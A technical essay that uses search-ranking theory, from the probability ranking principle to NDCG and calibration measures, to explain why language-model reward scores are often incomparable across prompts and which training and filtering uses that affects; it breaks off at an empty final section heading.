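# What Search Ranking Research Teaches About Calibrating Language Model Reward Scores

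## What search scores and reward scores leave undetermined

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model and training it on human judgements of which of two responses is better. They use the scores to train chatbots, pick the best of several draft answers and filter training data. For any one prompt, a decent reward model ranks the answers roughly as people would. But scores for different prompts aren't necessarily comparable, so a poem that scores 5 may not be better than an answer about tax that scores 1.

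Search engines have the same problem with queries and documents, and search researchers encountered it decades before anyone trained a reward model. Their formulas show what causes it.

### Scoring documents for a query

A *query* is the text a person types, which imperfectly expresses what they want to know. A *document* is anything the engine might return, including a product or an advertisement. A *relevance label* records a judgement of whether a document serves the need behind the query, sometimes as a grade rather than yes or no. Most ranking research assumes that a function gives every candidate document a number and the engine lists the documents from the highest number to the lowest. *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2022) calls this score-and-sort.

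The classic justification for sorting this way is the probability ranking principle, which Robertson set out and tested against objections in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (1977). "IR" is information retrieval, the academic name for search. The principle holds that a search engine serves its user as well as its data allow if it sorts documents from most to least likely to be relevant, using the best estimates it can make from those data. Robertson showed that this is true under certain assumptions and fails without them. The main assumption is that each document's relevance does not depend on the others. Two copies of the same news story violate this assumption, because the second is worth little to someone who has just read the first.

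A more important limit here is that the probability ranking principle can be proved only for a single query, as the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* warns. A proof about performance over many queries would need a rule for averaging across them, which the principle doesn't supply.

Since only the order within one query counted, search theorists felt free to throw away any part of a formula that did not affect it. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, do this in the open. They start from the odds that document d is relevant to query q, and split them with Bayes' rule into two factors:

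P(rel | d, q) / P(not rel | d, q) = [P(d | rel, q) / P(d | not rel, q)] × [P(rel | q) / P(not rel | q)]

The left factor of the product compares how probable the document's contents are among relevant documents with how probable they are among irrelevant ones. The right factor is the odds that a document is relevant before anyone looks at it. Those odds are the same for every document, so Robertson and Zaragoza drop them, then make a few approximations to derive BM25, one of the most successful scoring formulas in text search.

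Suppose a document's contents are 20 times as probable among relevant documents as among irrelevant ones. If the query is obscure and the prior odds of relevance are 1 to 1,000, the odds come to 0.02, a probability of about 2 percent. If the query is broad and the prior odds are 1 to 10, the odds come to 2, a probability of about 67 percent. The search score keeps only the factor of 20, so it is the same in both cases. Robertson and Zaragoza acknowledge that some tasks require an actual probability, such as adaptive filtering, where a system must judge each document as it arrives. They add that the missing prior odds are often very hard to estimate.

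Query likelihood, a later approach, goes the same way. Here the engine estimates a small language model for each document, in the simplest case just a table of word probabilities, and ranks documents by how probable each table makes the query. Zhai and Lafferty, in *A Study of Smoothing Methods for Language Models Applied to Information Retrieval*, write the logarithm of that probability, for a query of n words, as a sum of three terms:

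log p(q | d) = Σ log [pₛ(qᵢ | d) / (α(d) p(qᵢ | C))] + n log α(d) + Σ log p(qᵢ | C)

The first sum runs over the query words that occur in the document, and pₛ(qᵢ | d) is the probability of such a word under the document's model. The constant α(d) controls how much probability is assigned to words the document lacks. The last sum runs over all the query words and depends only on their frequency in the whole collection C. It is the same for every document, so Zhai and Lafferty leave it out of the ranking. This sum can still be large in magnitude. It is about −18 for a two-word query whose words each make up one in ten thousand words of the collection, and about −55 for four words at one in a million each.

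An earlier omission partly makes up for this one. The textbook treatment *Using query likelihood language models in IR* starts from P(d | q) = P(q | d) P(d) / P(q) and drops P(q), again because it is the same for all documents. If the collection's word frequencies give a fair estimate of P(q), the two dropped quantities nearly cancel, so omitting both leaves scores more comparable across queries than omitting P(q) alone. This is luck, since ranking gave nobody a reason to check whether they cancel.

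### Scoring responses to a prompt

Search terms apply to language models with little adjustment. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the query and the response as the retrieved passage. The language model then corresponds to the retriever, the fast first stage that produces candidates. The reward model corresponds to the reranker, the slower second stage that processes the query and document together and ranks the candidates. Sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward is equivalent to retrieving and then reranking.

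A relevance label in search belongs to one document, whereas the usual training record for a reward model is a *preference pair*: a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a person chose, and a response y⁻ that the person rejected. The record doesn't show whether both responses were excellent or both were terrible.

To turn pairs into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, the assumption is

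P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it, fitting the scores r by maximum likelihood means minimizing, on average over the pairs, the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The reward model's loss is low when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Search engineers use the same loss, called RankNet, to train rankers. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this loss or several other common ranking losses.

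Now take any function c(x) of the prompt alone, a *prompt offset*, and add it to every score for that prompt. The difference inside the loss becomes

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

so L has exactly the value it had before. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined for this reason: for any reward model there is a whole family of others, one for each choice of c(x), that fit the preference data equally well.

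Suppose a reward model scores two responses to prompt A and two to prompt B, and someone then adds 10 to both scores for B.

| | Better response | Worse response | Difference | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Prompt B | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Prompt B, plus 10 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 1.7 | 0.85 |

The change moves both of B's responses from below A's two to above them. Adding 4 instead of 10 would put B's better response at the top and its worse one at the bottom, with A's two in between. Nothing in training favors one of these orderings over another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that they all give the same result for every comparison within a prompt, and the same value for the standard accuracy measure for reward models, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. A decision that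 pools responses to different prompts, however, can change completely.

The dependence on x causes the harm. Adding 10 to every score for every prompt would raise A and B equally and leave the order unchanged.

Robertson and Zaragoza can name the quantity they discarded from the search formulas, and with enough data someone could estimate it and put it back. But the pairs used to train a Bradley-Terry reward model never contained the overall level of a prompt's scores, so no method can recover it from those pairs.

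There is evidence that the offsets in real reward models are not random. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the reward scores for each prompt. In theory, those averages contain an arbitrary c(x) and need not be learnable. But for one of the three reward models they tried, a linear model given only a numerical summary of the prompt's text explained between 46 and 59 percent of the variance in the averages on held-out prompts. They speculate that a reward model may settle on a single scale because it sees many prompts in training but few responses to each, and a single scale helps it generalize.

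Predictable averages are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because a reward model that gave every coding prompt 3 undeserved extra points would also have them. Predictability shows that the offset has structure, but we need labels from outside the model to tell whether that structure has anything to do with quality.

### Three uses of the word "calibrated"

Papers on this subject use "calibrated" for at least three different properties, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

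*Scale calibration* is agreement between scores and some outside quantity, such as a click rate or a human rating. Yan and colleagues call a scoring function scale calibrated if there is a monotonic function f such that f(score) equals the expected label for every candidate. The scores need not be ratings themselves, but the same f must convert them into ratings for every query.

*Preference calibration* concerns pairs of responses. Among all pairs where the model gives the higher-scoring response a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people should prefer that response about 70 percent of the time.

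*Uncertainty calibration* concerns how far to trust a score. If a system attaches a margin of error to each score, the margins should be wider where the scores are more often wrong. Yan and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this with their own subject.

A model can have perfect preference calibration and no scale calibration. Suppose, in the example above, that people actually prefer the better response 57 percent of the time on A and 85 percent on B, and that on a scale from 0 to 4 they rate A's responses 3.4 and 3.3 and B's responses 2.1 and 1.0. With the original scores the model has both properties, since the ratings rise steadily with the scores. Adding 10 to B's scores keeps the preference probabilities exactly right, but no increasing curve fits the ratings, because B's responses now score 11.2 and 9.5 with ratings of 2.1 and 1.0, while a response to A that scores 4.8 has a rating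 of 3.3. If we add 3.9 instead, the better responses to A and B both score 5.1, so no function of the score alone can return 3.4 for one and 2.1 for the other.

Doubling all four original scores has the reverse effect. It preserves scale calibration, because a single increasing curve still converts the scores into ratings, but it raises the preference probabilities to 0.65 and 0.97, which are both overconfident.

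*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes its reward model, trained on users' reactions in real conversations, as well calibrated. To test this, Peng and colleagues took the difference in score between the two responses in each benchmark pair. They used half the data to fit a sigmoid curve that converts differences into confidence, then checked confidence against accuracy on the other half. Any offset a prompt adds to both scores cancels in the difference, so the test would give the same result even if scores weren't comparable across prompts. Peng and colleagues evidently knew this, because they separately tested whether a single score could predict, across conversations, if the user reacted well or badly. The paper also describes the model's success on that test as calibration.

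*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) correctly notes that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning of its own. It gives the common advice to add a calibration layer for uses that need real confidence, such as deciding whether an answer is safe to release. But a layer that receives only the score cannot distinguish between the two responses that both score 5.1, so it also needs some information about the prompt.

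Prompt offsets also interfere with estimates of uncertainty. One popular method trains several reward models that differ only in their random starting points and treats disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that if each model learns its own C(x), the median and the minimum of their scores are meaningless. The minimum is meant to be a cautious estimate, but if one model's offset for a prompt is far below the rest, the minimum is that model's score for every response to the prompt. The spread of scores is also unreliable, because two models that agree on every preference can differ by 10 points on every score.

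To fix this, they add a small penalty during training on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every pair towards an average of zero. This makes the models in the group comparable with one another, but it does not make prompts comparable. With the differences in the example held fixed, A's responses would move to 0.15 and −0.15 and B's to 0.85 and −0.85, so B's better response, rated 2.1, would score above both of A's.

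## Deciding whether scores must be comparable across prompts

An arbitrary offset in a reward model's scores is harmless if the developer never uses the scores in a way that depends on it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this to any ambiguity the training data leaves in the reward function. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result in the intended use. If two of them lead to different results, collecting more data of the same kind won't resolve the ambiguity.

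Preference pairs leave the prompt offset c(x) free, and scores can also be distorted by a prompt-specific scale, a positive factor a(x) that stretches or shrinks the differences between responses to one prompt. In theory the Bradley-Terry model determines those differences, but it does so by assuming that annotators' errors follow the same distribution for every prompt, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains. If annotators are less reliable on legal questions than on recipes, their choices on legal questions will be closer to 50-50, and the fitted score differences there will be too small.

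A scorer can also get only the order right. Its scores are then an increasing function of the true scores, and that function may be the same for all prompts or differ from prompt to prompt.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Best-of-n selection samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores within a prompt matters, so applying a different increasing function to each prompt's scores, or replacing them with ranks, would not change which response is kept. Pairwise accuracy, the standard measure for reward models, also depends only on this order.

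Comparing two chatbots by their average score on the same prompts requires slightly more comparability across prompts. Prompt-specific offsets cancel because both chatbots get the same ones, but a prompt with stretched scores counts for more in the average.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. To keep it from drifting too far from the starting model π_ref, they usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

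maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Adding c(x) to every score for the prompt multiplies the numerator and every term in Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β). These factors cancel, so the optimal policy stays the same.

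A scale does not cancel. Multiplying the scores by a(x) turns the exponent into a(x)r(x, y)/β, which is what we would get by leaving the scores alone and changing the penalty from β to β/a(x). The ratio of two responses' probabilities shows both results at once:

log [π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x)] = log [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β

In the earlier example, the two responses to prompt A scored 5.1 and 4.8. If these are the only possible responses, the starting model gives each with probability one half, and β is 0.1, then the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response 95 percent of the time. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change this, but halving both lowers it to 82 percent.

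So Bradley-Terry training determines rewards only up to an offset for each prompt, and this kind of reinforcement learning ignores that offset. Rafailov and colleagues use this fact to avoid needing a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on preference pairs and treats β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] as its implicit reward. They prove that any reward function can be put in this form by adding an offset that depends only on the prompt.

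That choice of offset is convenient for training but does not measure quality. If all possible responses to a prompt are equally good, or all equally bad, the optimal policy is the same as the starting model and every implicit reward is log 1, or zero. Implicit rewards are therefore a poor tool for deciding which prompts have good answers.

Offsets cancel in the final result of training, but they can still make training noisier. The simplest training method, REINFORCE, raises the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. An offset adds the same push to every response. The effect averages out to zero over many samples, but it can be far from zero in a small sample. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline from the rewards first.

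### Group-normalized reinforcement learning

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, describe baselines computed from a group of responses to the same prompt as the default for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning. The best-known method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives each response an *advantage*, which determines how strongly the update favors or discourages it. In the original version, the advantage of response i is

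Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

for a group of G responses, where std is the standard deviation. If we replace every rᵢ with a·rᵢ + c, the offset drops out of the numerator, which becomes a times as large. The denominator also becomes a times as large, so the advantage doesn't change. GRPO therefore tolerates a different shift and a different positive scale for each prompt.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that with groups of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whatever the gap between the rewards, so applying any increasing function to the rewards would not change them. In larger groups, the gaps matter. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while rewards of 0, 1 and 10 give −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41. The order is the same, but training discourages the middle response only in the second case.

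This tolerance has a drawback. Vojnovic and Yun show that in very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation σ amounts to replacing the penalty β with βσ. A prompt whose responses barely differ in score then gets a weaker penalty than one whose responses differ widely. This is useful if the difference in spread is an artifact of the reward model, but it discards information if the choice of response really does matter more for some prompts.

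Some versions, including Dr. GRPO and RLOO, subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. RLOO uses the mean score of the *other* responses in the group. Subtracting the mean removes prompt-specific offsets but not prompt-specific differences in scale.

GRPO is less tolerant of rescaled scores when rewards are combined. If a developer adds a helpfulness score to a safety score, an offset in either still cancels, but rescaling only the helpfulness scores changes how much they count relative to safety. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that GRPO's preferences can change when individual reward functions are shifted and rescaled, and proposes another way to calculate the advantage that avoids this.

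Multiplying rewards causes a different problem. DARLING, a method that Gao and colleagues analyze, encourages variety by multiplying a response's quality q by 1 + λD, where D is its average distance from the rest of the group and λ sets the weight on variety. With an offset c in the quality score, the reward becomes

(q + c)(1 + λD) = q(1 + λD) + c + cλD

Subtracting the group mean removes c but not cλD, unless every response has the same D, as happens in groups of two. In larger groups, the offset gives unusual answers an extra bonus that varies arbitrarily from prompt to prompt.

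### Uses that compare prompts

Developers often build training data by sampling several responses to each of many prompts and keeping those that score well. Lambert describes keeping either the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses overall. The table uses Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, and adds a last column to show what happens when prompt 5 gets an offset of 0.25.

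| Prompt | Scores | Best per prompt | Top five overall | Top five overall, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | none |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none | 0.85, 0.75 |

The offset doesn't change which responses are chosen within a prompt, but it replaces two of the five responses selected overall. Prompt 1 disappears from the training data, and prompt 5 goes from no examples to two. An offset can also make the selected responses much worse. In the earlier example with prompts A and B, keeping the top two of the four responses gives an average human rating of 3.35 with the original scores, but only 1.55 after adding 10 to B's scores.

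It is less clear how much this affects the trained model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the top 30 percent of a training pool twice, using two sets of scores that differed only by prompt offsets. The two selections had a little under half of their examples in common. Models trained on them performed about equally well, but neither clearly beat the model they started from, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference.

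A single acceptance threshold has the same weakness as filtering, since an offset can push every answer to a prompt above or below the threshold. A threshold can also accept a different share of responses on new data. For five of the six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, a threshold that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer dataset kept 46 to 60 percent in its successor, HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2 rather than a shift in the scores.

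Comparing language models by their average reward is risky when they answer different prompts. In each of twenty trials, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski randomly assigned five models to different mixes of prompts and ranked them by average reward. The ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 trials, depending on the reward model.

When prompts share a sampling budget, how comparable their scores must be depends on the rule for allocating samples. If a system stops sampling once an answer reaches a fixed score, an offset that raises all of a prompt's scores can make it stop too early, and one that lowers them can make it waste samples. If the system instead gives the next sample to the prompt where it expects the largest improvement in the best score, offsets cancel, but prompts with stretched scores get too many samples.

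Normalizing rewards over a whole training batch also mixes scores from different prompts. *REINFORCE++* (2025) recommends normalizing advantages over the batch instead of within each prompt's group. Suppose a batch contains only the responses to A and B, with 10 added to B's scores. If we subtract the batch mean from the raw scores and divide by the batch standard deviation, B's worse response gets an advantage of +0.67 and A's better response gets −0.92.

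Over many samples, the undeserved pushes cancel, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the policy can't make every response to B more likely. But the pushes add noise, and the offsets inflate the standard deviation, which shrinks the useful differences within each prompt.

A developer can avoid most of this by subtracting a group baseline first. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes RLOO++, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, then normalizes over the batch. The subtraction removes any prompt-specific offset. Differences in scale between prompts remain, but the method avoids dividing by a tiny standard deviation when nearly all the answers in a group are correct or nearly all are wrong.

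The next table shows which changes to the scores do not affect the outcome of each use. "Offset and scale" means multiplying each prompt's scores by a positive factor and adding a constant, where both can differ between prompts.

| Use | Prompt offset | Offset and scale | Any increasing curve per prompt | One increasing curve for all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, best-of-n | yes | yes | yes | yes |
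| GRPO with groups of two | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| GRPO with larger groups | yes | yes | no | no |
| Optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning | yes | no | no | no |
| Dr. GRPO, RLOO, RLOO++ | yes | no | no | no |
| Average scores on the same prompts | yes | no | no | no |
| Next sample where the expected gain is largest | yes | no | no | no |
| Batch normalization without a group baseline | no, adds noise | no | no | no |
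| Average scores on different prompts | no | no | no | no |
| Keeping the top fraction of a pool | no | no | no | yes |
| One acceptance threshold | no | no | no | yes, if the threshold moves too |

The GRPO rows assume a single reward that depends only on the prompt and the response.

The last column means we can't simply rank these uses from least to most demanding. Filtering a pool requires the right order across prompts, whatever the size of the gaps between scores. KL-regularized reinforcement learning requires the right gaps within each prompt, but scores don't have to be comparable across prompts.

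### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to preserve order. People use neural classifiers for their accuracy even when their probabilities are overconfident, and likewise a reward model that ranks responses correctly can pick good ones even if its predicted preference probabilities are wrong. Writing r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one, they require that

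[r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)] × [r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)] > 0

for any two distinct prompt-response pairs. This makes r̂ an increasing function of r. In place of Bradley-Terry training, they propose an ordinary classifier that looks at one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's output before conversion to a probability serves as the score.

They name two uses for which order is enough. One is optimization by sampling, which includes best-of-n. The other is the contextual bandit, a problem in which a system repeatedly sees a situation and picks one action.

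Sun and colleagues' argument is right for best-of-n, but their condition is stricter than necessary. The condition covers pairs with different prompts, so it requires one increasing curve for all prompts, whereas best-of-n works with a separate increasing curve for each. A model that met the condition could also filter a pool correctly, but high accuracy on ordinary preference pairs is no evidence that the condition holds between prompts. They favor collecting comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would supply that evidence.

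The argument doesn't extend to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the starting model gives each with equal probability, and β is 1. The optimal policy gives the best response 67 percent of the time. Cubing the rewards to 0, 1 and 8 keeps their order but raises this to 99.9 percent, which almost eliminates the variety that the penalty should protect. GRPO with groups of three or more has a similar problem, as in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 10.

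Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees with annotators often enough will probably agree with the true reward. The proof requires agreement above 85 percent. But in their example, annotators label only about 67 to 84 percent of pairs correctly, depending on their skill and how much the responses differ. Even a perfect reward model would agree with those labels only that often, so the guarantee doesn't apply to data this noisy.

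### Search results and advertising auctions

An ordinary page of search results only has to be in the right order, but in advertising the values of the scores matter too. Yan and colleagues explain that advertising systems rank ads by predicted click-through rate, the probability that a user will click, and also use this prediction to calculate how much an advertiser pays per click.

A simplified auction shows why order isn't enough. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click for an ad with a predicted click rate of 5 percent, and another bids $3 for an ad with a predicted rate of 3 percent. The auction multiplies each bid by the predicted click rate, which gives 10 cents and 9 cents per showing. The first advertiser wins and pays $1.80 per click, the lowest price that would still have won.

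If both predictions are 5 percentage points higher, the first ad still has the higher predicted click rate, 10 percent against 8, but bid times predicted rate is now 20 cents for the first ad and 24 cents for the second. The second advertiser wins and pays $2.50 per click. If the original predictions were right, only 3 percent of users will click on this ad, so the search engine earns 7.5 cents per showing instead of 9.

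According to Yan and colleagues, this is a major reason why advertising systems kept using pointwise losses, which tie each score to its own label, even though pairwise and listwise losses can rank better. They add that relying on pointwise losses reduces search engines' revenue and gives users worse results. Search researchers therefore had a financial reason to look for models that could both rank well and predict click rates accurately.

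The auction involves only one query, so scores can need an absolute scale even when nobody compares them across queries. The same is true of a reward model if a developer weighs its scores against something measured in other units, such as the cost of generating another answer.

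## Measuring ranking within prompts and comparability across prompts

A reward model can rank the answers to every prompt perfectly and still be useless for filtering a pool of answers to different prompts, because its scores may not be comparable across prompts. Scores can also show which prompts received good answers without showing which answer to a prompt is best. A developer who needs both accurate ranking within prompts and comparable scores across them has to measure both. Search researchers have standard measures for each property, though some of these measures mix the two.

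### Measures from search

The usual measure of ranking quality is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list. For one query, the discounted cumulative gain is

DCG@k = Σ (2^yᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

where the sum runs over the first k positions and yᵢ is the relevance label of the document in position i. The logarithm gives full credit in first place, 63 percent in second and 50 percent in third. NDCG divides this total by the highest total that any order could achieve, so a perfect order scores 1. Only the order within a query matters.

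*Learning Theory and Algorithms for Revenue Management in Sponsored Search* (2018) defines AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as the chance that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. In search, the positives are relevant or clicked documents. An offset added to all of a query's scores cancels if both documents must come from the same query, but not if they can come from different queries.

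Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model*, use a grouped AUC for advertising at Alibaba. They compute AUC separately for each user, then average the results, weighted by how many ads each user saw. They prefer it to overall AUC because it agrees better with performance in the live system. But when AUC is grouped by query, a query whose documents are all relevant or all irrelevant has no pairs to compare, so it is left out, however wrong its scores are.

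Log loss tests the predicted probabilities themselves. For N documents with labels yᵢ of 0 or 1 and predictions pᵢ, it is

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Confident mistakes receive the largest penalty. Expected calibration error instead compares average predictions with average labels. In *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) compute it within each query. They sort a query's documents by prediction, divide them into ten bins of about equal size, and find the gap between the average prediction and the average label in each bin. Then they average the gaps over bins and queries.

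Here is a small example with two queries. The last column adds 3 to query 2's scores before the sigmoid function turns them into probabilities.

| Document | Relevant | Prediction | Prediction with offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1, ranked first | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Query 1, ranked second | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Query 1, ranked third | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Query 2, ranked first | yes | 0.40 | 0.93 |
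| Query 2, ranked second | no | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Query 2, ranked third | no | 0.10 | 0.69 |

For query 1, the DCG is 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order would put both relevant documents first and score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is 0.92. One of the query's two relevant-irrelevant pairs is in the right order, so its AUC is 0.5. Query 2 scores 1 on both measures. Three documents are too few for ten bins, so we can treat each query as a single bin when computing calibration error.

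| Measure | Original | With offset |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG, average of both queries | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| AUC per query, average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUC over all documents | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Log loss | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Calibration error within queries | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Computing the calibration error within queries matters. A model that predicted 0.5 for all six documents would be perfectly calibrated overall, because three of the six are relevant. But two-thirds of query 1's documents are relevant and only one-third of query 2's, so the model's error within each query would be 0.17. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in Google's search advertising. Standard training makes total predicted clicks match total actual clicks, but individual predictions are often still wrong. Auctions require the prediction for each ad to be right relative to the other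 ads and to showing no ad.

The within-query version is less reliable when each query has few documents. One of Bai and colleagues' datasets averages 24 documents per query, so each bin holds only two or three. Because the labels are 0 or 1, even correct probabilities would leave a gap in most bins.

Poor log loss can come from a scale that is wrong in the same way for every query, so it doesn't prove that scores have query offsets. Bai and colleagues trained a ranker with a softmax loss, which compares the documents in a list and ignores any constant added to all their scores. On the Istella dataset, it ranked better than a model trained to predict each label separately, with an NDCG of 0.684 against 0.656, but its log loss was 60.6 against 0.061. Fitting one increasing curve to all its scores cut the log loss to 0.063 and left the NDCG unchanged, so almost all of the original loss came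 from the common scale, not from offsets between queries.

Sheng and colleagues found a similar split between ranking and calibration on Alibaba's data. A listwise model had a higher grouped AUC than the existing pointwise model (0.671 against 0.664) but predicted 27 times as many clicks as users made. A developer can check whether scores are comparable across prompts by first fitting a single curve and then examining the error that remains.

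### Pairwise accuracy and RewardBench

The standard tests of reward models resemble per-query AUC. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, measures pairwise accuracy, where random guessing scores 50 percent.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made this test harder. In most of its domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must give the correct one the highest score, so guessing gets 25 percent. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70 percent of the prompts are previously unreleased messages from real users. Earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from tests of chatbots, which makes it hard to tell whether a model that scores well on them would also do well on new prompts. Reward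 models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original.

The Ties domain uses prompts with several correct answers, so it tests more than whether a reward model scores a single best answer highest. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score them all about equally and well above the wrong ones. Part of the Ties score depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

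Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts performance in practice. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other tests, and the results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. The benchmark predicted reinforcement learning results less well. Among 17 reward models, the poor ones gave worse results, but the decent and good ones were about equally useful. Reward models built from a different starting model than the chatbot being trained did much worse than their benchmark scores suggested.

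Neither benchmark can detect a prompt offset, because even the gaps that count towards the Ties score are between responses to the same prompt. The best-of-16 experiment couldn't detect one either, for the same reason.

The problem is how the benchmarks use their data, and some existing data would support a broader test. The PPE benchmark, which Frick, Li and colleagues describe in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and every response is labeled correct or incorrect. A developer could pool all 81,760 responses and check whether the high-scoring ones are correct more often.

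### Why overall correlation is not enough

The correlation between scores and ratings across all rated responses can hide poor ranking within prompts, though it is affected by prompt offsets. Suppose a reward model scores two responses to each of three prompts, and people rate the responses from 0 to 10.

| Prompt | Scores | Ratings | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8 | 8, 9 | no |
| Medium | 6, 5 | 5, 6 | no |
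| Hard | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | yes |

The reward model gets only one of the three pairs right, even though the overall correlation is 0.95. Using it to pick the better response to each prompt gives an average rating of 5.33, slightly worse than the 5.5 expected from picking at random. Nearly all of the correlation comes from easy prompts having higher scores and higher ratings than hard ones. The same scores are good for filtering, because the two highest-scoring responses of the six are also the two with the best ratings.

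Machine translation researchers have dealt with this problem for years, since they also score several outputs for the same input. *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes a "no-grouping" correlation, computed over all translations, from a "group-by-item" correlation, computed among translations of the same source text and then averaged. The field's annual competition for automatic scoring methods traditionally used the group-by-item correlation, switched to no-grouping in 2021, and reported both in 2022.

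*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes a direct check in the competition's 2024 edition, which included "sentinel" scorers that researchers had trained on human ratings while deliberately withholding information. One of them reads only the source text, so it gives every translation of that text the same score and can't rank them. Any ungrouped correlation it achieves must come from differences between source texts. The equivalent for reward models would be a scorer that reads only the prompt. If it agrees with the ratings nearly as well as the reward model does, the overall correlation is weak evidence of how well the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt.

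Real reward models can also rank responses fairly well within prompts even when their scores have a low overall correlation with ratings. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that six reward models put 70 to 77 percent of response pairs with different ratings in the right order, but the rank correlation between the models' scores and the ratings over all responses was only 0.30 to 0.50.

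### Testing selection from a pool

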